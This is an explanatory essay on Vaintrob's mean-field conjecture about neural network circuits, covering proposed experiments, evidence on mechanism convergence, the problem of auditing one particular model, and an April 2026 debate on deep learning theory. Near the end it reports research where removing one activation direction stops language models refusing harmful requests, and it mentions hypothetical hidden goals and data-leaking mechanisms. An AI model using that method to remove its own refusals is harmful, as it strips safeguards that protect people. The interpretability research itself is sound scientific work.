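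Even in an ideal mean-field network, the number of jobs needed depends on the tolerance. In the earlier example with one training input, each neuron contributes $aw$ and the network outputs 2/3. Shuffling $w$ among all the neurons destroys its correlation with $a$, and the output falls to zero. Shuffling $w$ separately within the neurons with positive $w$ and those with negative $w$ gives 0.42, and shuffling within four equal groups ordered by $w$ gives 0.57. More groups bring the output closer to 2/3. The conjecture therefore predicts that the number of jobs needed for a given accuracy stays the same as the network widens, but it does not predict a particular number.

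If the conjecture is true, the number of neurons per job should grow in proportion to the network's width, so a network 16 times as wide should have about 16 times as many neurons for each job. Rubin and colleagues' estimate for specialisation under lazy scaling gives only four times as many, and a circuit that depends on one strong neuron would still have one. Researchers would have to track the same circuit across widths, because a wider network may also learn new skills. Repeating the count with more data instead of more neurons would test whether jobs stop changing after $D_0$ examples, which the theorem doesn't settle.

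The nearest existing experiment replaced every neuron in an image classifier at once. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) measured how the weights in each layer vary together, then drew new neurons at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances. Before drawing each layer, they rotated its distribution to match the new neurons in the previous layer. At large widths, the redrawn network classified 85 per cent of images correctly, or 89 per cent with a retrained final classifier, compared with 92 per cent for the original. It failed at small widths. This is good evidence that individual neurons can be replaceable, but the networks had fixed spatial filters, and the experiment tested a whole network rather than one circuit.

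### Keeping a random subset

Suppose, as an illustration, that a circuit's output is the average contribution of 400 interchangeable neurons, and that these contributions have a spread of 1. If a researcher keeps 100 at random and averages those, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{300}{399}}\approx0.087 .$$

A circuit that depends on one of the 400 neurons disappears three times in four.

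A lazy network would also fail this test, although its computation involves every neuron. The neurons' contributions mostly cancel in the full sum, but removing neurons at random disrupts that cancellation. If 100 of 400 neurons are kept and the sum is rescaled to make up for the missing ones, the typical error is $\sqrt{400/100-1}\approx1.73$, which is larger than an output of 1.

| Neurons kept, out of 400 | Typical error, mean-field | Typical error, lazy | Chance of losing a one-neuron circuit |
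|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.087 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 94% |

Researchers should look at the results for many subsets of neurons, not just the average. The errors should form a narrow bell curve if the circuit is redundant, and two clusters if it consists of one neuron, because each subset either includes that neuron or leaves it out.

Theory and experiment both support the prediction for whole networks. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) considered mean-field networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small steps. It proved that keeping only $M$ neurons changes the loss by at most about a constant times $\sqrt{\log M/M}$, regardless of the network's original width. *Mean-field analysis for heavy ball methods* (2022) tested networks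 with 200 to 12,800 neurons per hidden layer on handwritten digits. The error from dropping a random half of the neurons shrank as a power of the width.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, came closest to the proposed test. They kept random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, without retraining. Above a critical size of roughly 50 to 200 neurons, depending on the task, the gap between the error of a subset of $w$ neurons and the best achievable error shrank as $1/\sqrt w$. These subsets carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. Extra width beyond this point mostly added copies of existing features, as the conjecture predicts.

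But this redundancy appeared only in networks that were trained with weight regularization and fitted their training data perfectly. The need for regularization is consistent with the mean-field account. The need for a perfect fit gives some reason to doubt that language models would show the same redundancy, since they do not predict their training text perfectly.

Retraining the readout makes the test much weaker, because it can repair the cancellations in a lazy network. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that on a task with ten classes, a new classifier using a random 20 per cent of an image network's last-layer neurons came within 5 per cent of the accuracy achieved with all of them. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, keeping 90 per cent of the full accuracy required about 80 per cent of the neurons. Redundancy therefore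 depends on the task as well as the layer, which is a good reason to test individual circuits, though no one seems to have done so in a language model.

### Regrowing neurons in a language model

Vaintrob and Greenspan have rebuilt a layer from neurons trained separately against a frozen background, but only in a toy network with two inputs. A commenter on their post recognised the idea from microbial ecology, where researchers add one species to a model community and solve for a consistent outcome.

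In a language model, researchers could freeze all the weights, record how changes in one layer's output would affect the loss, and train thousands of new neurons separately on that signal. The new neurons would need the same weight penalty as the originals. If the conjecture is right, they should learn the circuit's functions in about the same proportions as the original neurons. The exception is a function that one specialised neuron already performs completely, because little error remains to train another. Deleting that neuron and repeating the experiment should then make new neurons learn its function. A suitable control would be to freeze an early checkpoint instead, since if new neurons learned the same functions there, the finished model would not be the cause.

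### Adding tasks and removing circuits

If emergent regularization occurs, adding unrelated tasks should change a circuit in the same way as a stronger weight penalty. Researchers could test this first on modular addition, whose circuit is already well understood. They could train one set of networks on addition plus 0, 10 or 100 other tasks, and another set on addition alone with a range of penalties. For each number of extra tasks, a single penalty should reproduce the circuit's weight norm, number of neurons and shape of weight distribution. A match on all three would support the prediction, because a penalty chosen to fit one of them would be unlikely to fit the other two by accident.

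The addition examples must keep the same weight in the loss throughout. Otherwise, addition would become rarer, which alone would strengthen its effective penalty. Nakhleh and colleagues did not compare the resulting change with a range of penalties in their experiment with 100 random tasks.

Removing circuits tests interaction more directly. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in an output score when a researcher removes circuit $A$ or $B$, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the change when both are gone. Their interaction is

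$$I=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B .$$

If removing circuit $A$ or circuit $B$ alone lowers the score by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, $I$ is zero. If the circuits are backups for each other, removing either may have no effect while removing both lowers the score by 1, so $I=-1$. If $B$ needs $A$'s output, removing either or both may lower the score by 1, so $I=1$. The conjecture allows this last case, which it treats as hierarchy. For other pairs, it predicts that $I$ is close to zero, with small deviations due to shared neurons.

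Researchers should measure the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion is nonlinear, so if they measured the loss, two circuits that simply add to the same score could appear to interact. They would also have to allow for components that the two circuits share, because removing both circuits would partly remove the same thing twice. Li and Subramani found that, under one ranking method, component-level circuits for different tasks shared more than half of their combined components on average.

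Backup mechanisms are the most likely problem for the conjecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that neural networks often contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Qin and colleagues' critical units are an example, since any one of them could keep a model working. Backups would not refute the conjecture if they were copies within one circuit, but researchers would have to show this independently, for example by swapping neurons between them.

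### Predicting an induction head

The most demanding test is to predict the distribution of an induction head's weights. A theorist would solve the mean-field equations for repeated patterns, estimate the effective penalty from the rest of the model, and publish the prediction before anyone measured the weights. The prediction should fit the measured weights better than a simple alternative, such as a bell curve with the same variance. Guth and colleagues showed that covariances can capture much of what a network has learned, but they measured the covariances after training.

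Nobody seems to have made such a prediction, and the theory is not yet developed enough to make one. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem does not cover attention, and Rubin and colleagues' results for attention predict how quantities scale, not the whole distribution. The meaning of width is also unclear. An induction circuit may have only two heads, so its width would have to be the number of dimensions within each head or the number of heads that do the same job. A theorist would have to choose a definition in advance, since they could otherwise explain away a failed prediction by changing it.

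### When an interaction counts as a shared resource

The claim about interaction has a similar problem. If removing two circuits had an unexpected joint effect, a defender of the conjecture could propose a new resource that the two circuits share. A network with 1,000 circuits has 499,500 pairs of circuits. A separate resource for each pair could explain any pattern of interactions, so the claim would rule out nothing.

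The mean-field idea of a background suggests a stricter definition. Let $r(B)$ be the amount of a resource that circuit $B$ uses. The resource would count as shared only if the other circuits affect circuit $A$ through their total use,

$$R_A=\sum_{B\ne A}r(B),$$

and not through which circuits they are. Researchers would have to name the resource before the experiment and measure $r(B)$ without looking at $B$'s effect on $A$. The number of resources would also have to stay small as the number of circuits grows.

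Under this definition, researchers could also test the claim by training a network in which an unrelated circuit $C$ replaces $B$ and makes the same use of every named resource. Circuit $A$ should stay the same. If it changes, the interaction is specific to that pair, and the claim fails unless one circuit uses the other's output.

Weight norm could meet this definition. The "mass term" through which features interact in Vaintrob's description of superposition could too, if it depends only on the features' combined strength. The frozen noise in crowded layers does not meet it, because that noise depends on which features share neurons. The definition therefore needs to allow random disturbances whose typical size the theory predicts. In the earlier example, where two features share about 10 neurons on average, a pair that shared 16 would be unremarkable, but a supposedly unrelated pair that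 shared 100 would count against the claim.

Hierarchy needs a similar restriction, since later layers can read almost anything that earlier ones compute. Separation of scales would supply one if researchers specified in advance which of one circuit's outputs another circuit uses. They should also fix the decomposition before running the tests. Otherwise a defender of the conjecture could blame every failure on a wrong choice of circuits, and there can be many to choose from, as with Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits for one task.

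"Effectively infinite" also needs a numerical threshold. For instance, a circuit could qualify if dropping a random half of its neurons changes its output by less than 10 per cent. Vaintrob expects some circuits to fail such a test, so a few failures would not refute the conjecture. Researchers would have to report how much of the network's performance depends on the circuits that pass.

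## Whether the conjecture could be a complete theory of interpretability

Vaintrob does not expect mean-field theory and emergent regularization to form a complete theory of real networks. He hopes they can explain some of the simpler mechanisms that are spread over many neurons, such as induction heads, or at least that the same mathematics applies to them. His doubts concern circuits that depend on single neurons, circuits that mix lazy and learned behaviour, and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

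Even if all four claims held for nearly every circuit in a model, researchers would still need to know whether the model uses the circuits the theory describes, how thousands of circuits combine into one decision, and what that particular model does in rare cases.

### From the same function to the same mechanism

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem compares what networks compute, so it doesn't show that they compute it in the same way. Vaintrob argues from parsimony that two models that predict the same data well are likely to learn similar patterns from it, so an interpretation of the infinitely wide network may also fit a narrow one. He gives natural latents as an example of this kind of reasoning.

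Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied when one learner's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ contains no further information about $X_2$.
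- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, measuring the molecules in one region adds almost no information about those in the other.

If Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural, any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation determines it. This is because Bob's latent must capture everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, including $\Lambda$. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each. The theorem is also robust to small violations of the conditions.

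The argument needs more than the existence of a natural latent, because a network can solve a task without computing it. Four-bit parity is an example. Let $X_1$ be bits 1 and 2, and let $X_2$ be bits 3 and 4 together with the answer. The parity of bits 1 and 2 is then an exact natural latent, because either side determines it and nothing else connects the two sides. The earlier six-gate network computes this parity on its way to the answer. The network that counts the ones does not, since its count can be two whether bits 1 and 2 are equal or different.

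This does not contradict the theorem, because the count fails the mediation condition. If the count is one and bit 1 is on, bits 3 and 4 must both be off, so the two sides still depend on each other. The guarantee therefore covers only networks whose internal variables satisfy this condition, and Vaintrob and Hänni's result does not show that trained networks have such variables. The natural latent also depends on how the bits are divided into sides. Grouping bit 1 with bit 3 makes their parity the natural latent, which neither network computes.

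The argument works best for facts that leave traces throughout the data, such as the language of a text, and less well for the steps of an algorithm. Even where it works, it shows only that the information is present in the other model. That model might never use the information, since even a random layer contains the AND of every pair of its inputs. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents do not always exist. They suggest, as an intuition and not a theorem, that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent them.

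### Evidence on whether mechanisms converge

Trained networks do resemble one another in some ways. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on images and on text, represent their inputs more similarly as they become larger and more capable. Different image generators can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and two networks with similar representations could still use different circuits.

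Evidence about circuits is less encouraging. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of the small language model Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They took the outputs of a few attention heads from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them at the last word of the original prompt, and checked whether the model switched to that answer.

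All ten runs were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. The smallest set of heads that switched the answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads. In the run followed most closely, the size of the smallest set changed twelve times between training step 20,000 and the end of training, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

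A defender of the conjecture could reply that five heads may share the job that one head does elsewhere, so the algorithm could be the same. The 90 per cent threshold also exaggerates small differences, but it cannot explain why the best single head switched the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another. At the very least, a researcher cannot tell from the function alone where the circuit is or how redundant it is.

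Parsimony may also leave too many candidate explanations. In one experiment, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the parity of two bits. The network contained 85 subnetworks that each computed parity perfectly alone, and each subnetwork had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Preferring the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation.

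The idea of jobs removes part of this ambiguity. If 400 neurons have the same job and any 100 are enough, an astronomical number of circuits share one description. But this does not help choose between explanations that assign different logic gates to the same neurons. More hopefully, networks trained on several tasks had fewer possible explanations, with the number falling until there were four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks, which might leave them with even fewer possible explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates in a large model to check.

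Gradient descent does not always find the most compact solution. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studied small networks that draw a picture by computing the colour at each position. To draw a symmetrical skull, a network could compute one side and reuse the result for the other, but networks trained by gradient descent usually developed two uncorrelated pathways, one for each side, even though the picture looked right.

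How much two mechanisms agree also depends on the level of description. The clock and pizza networks for modular addition differ in detail. Zhong and colleagues explain that the clock must multiply its inputs, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that pizza neurons look identical to simpler ones once the inputs are reordered. Vaintrob accepts that activation functions and training methods can affect the mechanism. His argument therefore needs a level of description coarse enough to ignore such details but fine enough to distinguish real alternatives, since at the coarsest level every correct network "adds the two numbers".

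Some researchers would not require a unique mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a good reply if the explanations also predict the same results when someone changes the network, but they may not. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ under intervention.

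### From the circuits to the whole network

A complete list of circuits might still not explain a decision. Suppose a model approves a loan if a certain score is positive, and 200 circuits contribute to the score. If 105 of them add 1 and 95 subtract 1, the score is 10. No single circuit accounts for the approval, because the model would still approve without it. Removing any 11 of the 105 favourable circuits would reverse the decision, and there are about 250 trillion ways to choose those 11. Two hundred is a realistic number, since an average of 205 subcomponents mattered at each position in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

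The conjecture's claim that circuits interact only in limited ways would help a great deal here. If 200 circuits could interact in any way, a researcher might have to test about $10^{60}$ combinations to know what they do together. If their effects add up, 200 measurements are enough to predict the result of removing any group. Those measurements would be useful for predicting or changing the model, even if a list of 200 numbers gives little insight.

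Grouping the circuits would shorten the list. If, say, 60 of the 105 favourable circuits respond to the applicant's income, "mainly because of income" might be a fair summary. The conjecture includes no rule for forming such groups or for deciding what a summary may leave out. Scale-aware interpretability is meant to supply one, but it is still mostly a plan.

Some descriptions of a whole network do not start from its circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, discusses work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time. Researchers sorted the networks' internal activity into distinct states and described the decision process as movement between them. Such a description can cover a long series of decisions without identifying the mechanism behind each step.

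Simon and colleagues expect to need several levels of explanation. They compare the theory of learning to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. On this view, the conjecture would connect the theory of learning to mechanistic interpretability. To tell whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, for example, researchers would still need an account of how circuits produce goals.

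### From typical networks to one particular network

A mean-field theory predicts how weights are distributed in a typical trained network, but an auditor usually needs to know about one particular model, and often about something it does rarely. Suppose a model leaks private data after a phrase that occurs in one text in a million, and the mechanism uses 10 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, or 0.1 per cent. If each leak adds one nat to the loss on that text, the average loss rises by a millionth of a nat. A theory that predicts the weight distribution and the loss to within 1 per cent would fit the model equally well with or without the leak.

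This limitation applies to much of deep learning theory. Simon and colleagues say the theory they foresee aims more at accurate predictions for the average case than at rigorous bounds for the worst case. A commenter on one review of their paper noted that almost anything can behave like a gas under the right conditions, but how a piece of metal fatigues or breaks can depend on the particular piece. Similarly, a rare hidden mechanism can depend on the particular network, so a theory of the average case may miss it.

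A general theory can still help researchers study a particular model. The mean-field description is conditional on the background, which a researcher could measure in that model instead of deriving it for a typical one. The researcher could then look more closely at neurons that did not fit any expected job. This would be useful if few neurons stood out, but specialised neurons and the frozen noise in crowded layers would stand out too, and no one has shown that an auditor could distinguish them from a dangerous mechanism.

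Direct experiments can establish facts about one model without a theory of typical weights. He, Wu and colleagues worked out the minimum number of experiments needed. For a claim about a model, let $D^*$ be the information that each experiment provides, on average, against the nearest alternative for which the claim is false. To keep the probability of wrongly accepting a claim to at most $\alpha$, a procedure that is certain to accept a true claim needs on average at least

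$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

experiments. Suppose that the claim is that certain heads switch the answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts, and that $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the minimum is about 180 experiments. If it is 91 per cent, the minimum is about 5,200. Claims close to the threshold are expensive because $D^*$ shrinks with the square of the gap.

The researchers then tested claims on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and 45,000 experiments each, and predicted the number of experiments fairly well in advance. In each of five models, they also certified, with at most 200 experiments, that removing a single direction from the model's activations stops it from refusing most harmful requests. The models then refused at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared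 with 65 to 91 per cent before.

Unlike the conjecture, these statements describe one particular model, but they still concern its average behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Even 45,000 random prompts have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a phrase that occurs once in a million texts. To find a mechanism that responds only to such a phrase, researchers must either search for unusual inputs or recognise the mechanism from the weights. A theory of circuits could help with the second approach, but it would have to describe individual departures from the average.

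### Whether people could read the background

Vaintrob would explain a network in terms of the background and its jobs instead of individual neurons. But the background contains one number for each training example and, in deeper networks, one for every pair of examples in each layer. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, that is about 1.8 billion numbers per layer. Two layers of 4,096 neurons have about 17 million weights between them, so the explanation would be about a hundred times larger than the set of weights it explains.

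Vaintrob expects the background to stop getting more complicated once the network has trained on as much data as the task's characteristic size, $D_0$. If $D_0$ is 100, then 100 numbers might be enough, or 5,050 for the pairs, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

A short list of numbers can also be hard to understand. Rubin and colleagues could reduce the background for modular addition to a single meaningful number because they knew the symmetries of the addition table. Nobody knows comparable symmetries for ordinary language, and a researcher could not tell from a list of similarities between sentences alone that a circuit detects sarcasm.

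Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They note that it is hard to write down a mathematical function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, and that this difficulty is why people use deep learning. Vaintrob's jobs are easy to read in a logic circuit because people already have names for the gates. In a language model, researchers would still have to find out what each job responds to, as they now do for neurons and learned features.

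### The April 2026 debate

In April 2026, Vaintrob took part in a dispute on the forum LessWrong about deep learning theory as a whole. The doubts about particular networks and practical use were central to it.

The paper by Simon and colleagues that prompted much of it presents a programme called learning mechanics, which aims to predict training, internal representations and final weights from first principles. The programme includes the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones. Finite size would then generally make a network worse, while saving computation and data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that larger networks could not get another way. The hypothesis resembles Vaintrob's claim about effectively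 infinite width but applies to whole networks instead of individual circuits.

LawrenceC, a sceptic of deep learning theory, replied in *Quick Paper Review* that the paper made a better case for the existence of some theory than for its breadth or usefulness. He saw one notable practical success, the rules for choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. He argued that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone auditing one. In the comments he added that toy models of superposition had arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory used techniques derived from them.

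In a comment on another of his posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob defended theory with an analogy to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then understood the hydrogen atom well and had several useful approximations, but they could not explain most of the Sun's behaviour. It would have been a mistake to conclude that they were on the wrong track. He sees today's toy models, infinite-width limits and sparse autoencoders as similar pieces of an unfinished science.

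LawrenceC answered that those physicists already knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from. He compared scaling laws to the statistical relationships between the mass and brightness of stars, and said deep learning theory had only a very rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. He wanted more investment in theory, as long as a new approach offered a clear insight or interesting experimental results.

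His post concerned a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which image classifiers memorised randomly assigned labels, in one case reaching 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. The same kind of network could therefore either generalise or memorise, so the complexity of the whole class of networks could not explain why a network generalised. Mean-field theory avoids this objection because its notion of complexity applies to the task. A small circuit can compute parity, but no small circuit can reproduce a long table of random labels, so Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem does not predict that a network will generalise from such a table.

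A few days later, after conversations with Vaintrob and Hänni, LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated infinite width mainly with the lazy limit, which he still considered a poor description of how networks learn. He now credited mean-field theory, and the work extending it to deep networks, with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. He planned to recommend the subject to mathematically minded newcomers.

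He changed his mind only partly. He still thought researchers were far from explaining why trained networks generalise, why some architectures work, or which particular features a network learns. He also doubted that the successful rules for choosing training settings would matter much for safety. The exchange strengthened the case that mean-field theory is worth pursuing, but his objection about individual networks remained.

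### Other starting points

Researchers who work with learned features start from a trained model and look for directions in its activity that people can interpret. They do not need to assume anything about infinite width or Bayesian learning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this approach is limited because features describe a layer's activity in isolation, while many behaviours come from components that work together across layers. Circuits are meant to describe how these components work together. The conjecture could help by predicting which circuits should form and how much they can interfere with each other, and the feature-based approach can supply the names that mean-field quantities lack.

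Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, has more in common with Vaintrob's approach. It also uses Bayesian learning to explain why networks with very many parameters can prefer simple solutions. For a region of similar solutions, the negative logarithm of its posterior weight is approximately

$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

up to a constant common to all regions, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the lowest loss in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is small if the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much. A simpler solution can therefore win even if its loss is slightly higher. Researchers in this field also study training as a sequence of sudden changes from one kind of solution to another.

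In the comments on LawrenceC's second thoughts, a critic who works with Vaintrob questioned whether this formula is useful for very wide networks. It omits terms that do not grow with $n$ but can grow with the width. If the prior penalises a solution by 0.19 nats per neuron, the penalty for a network of 10,000 neurons is 1,900 nats. With $\lambda=10$ and a million examples, the term $\lambda\log n$ is only 138. The critic expected wide networks to generalise before the formula's terms exceeded the omitted ones.

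A defender replied that scientists often use such approximations successfully where they can't prove that they hold, and that only experiments can settle where this one works. He also conceded that the theory shows how large Bayesian models can generalise but does not yet explain why they do. Both sides still have to connect Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Simon and colleagues think singular learning theory pursues the same goal as their own programme in a different way, so the two approaches could complement each other.

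Other researchers look for useful tools without a general theory. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split in interpretability between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory science, and a pragmatic one, which mostly wants to intervene in particular cases. The experiments on refusal show that the pragmatic approach can reliably change a safety-relevant behaviour without explaining how the model recognises a harmful request or how training produced the mechanism.

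Principles of Intelligence, where Vaintrob works, assumes that making advanced AI safe will take more than persuasive explanations of individual behaviours. If that is right, the conjecture is worth studying even if it covers only some circuits. A tool that works on the models tested so far may fail on the next one, and a theory could help predict when. The pragmatic camp can reply that its tools already work on large language models, whereas no one has yet used mean-field theory to explain a circuit in one.
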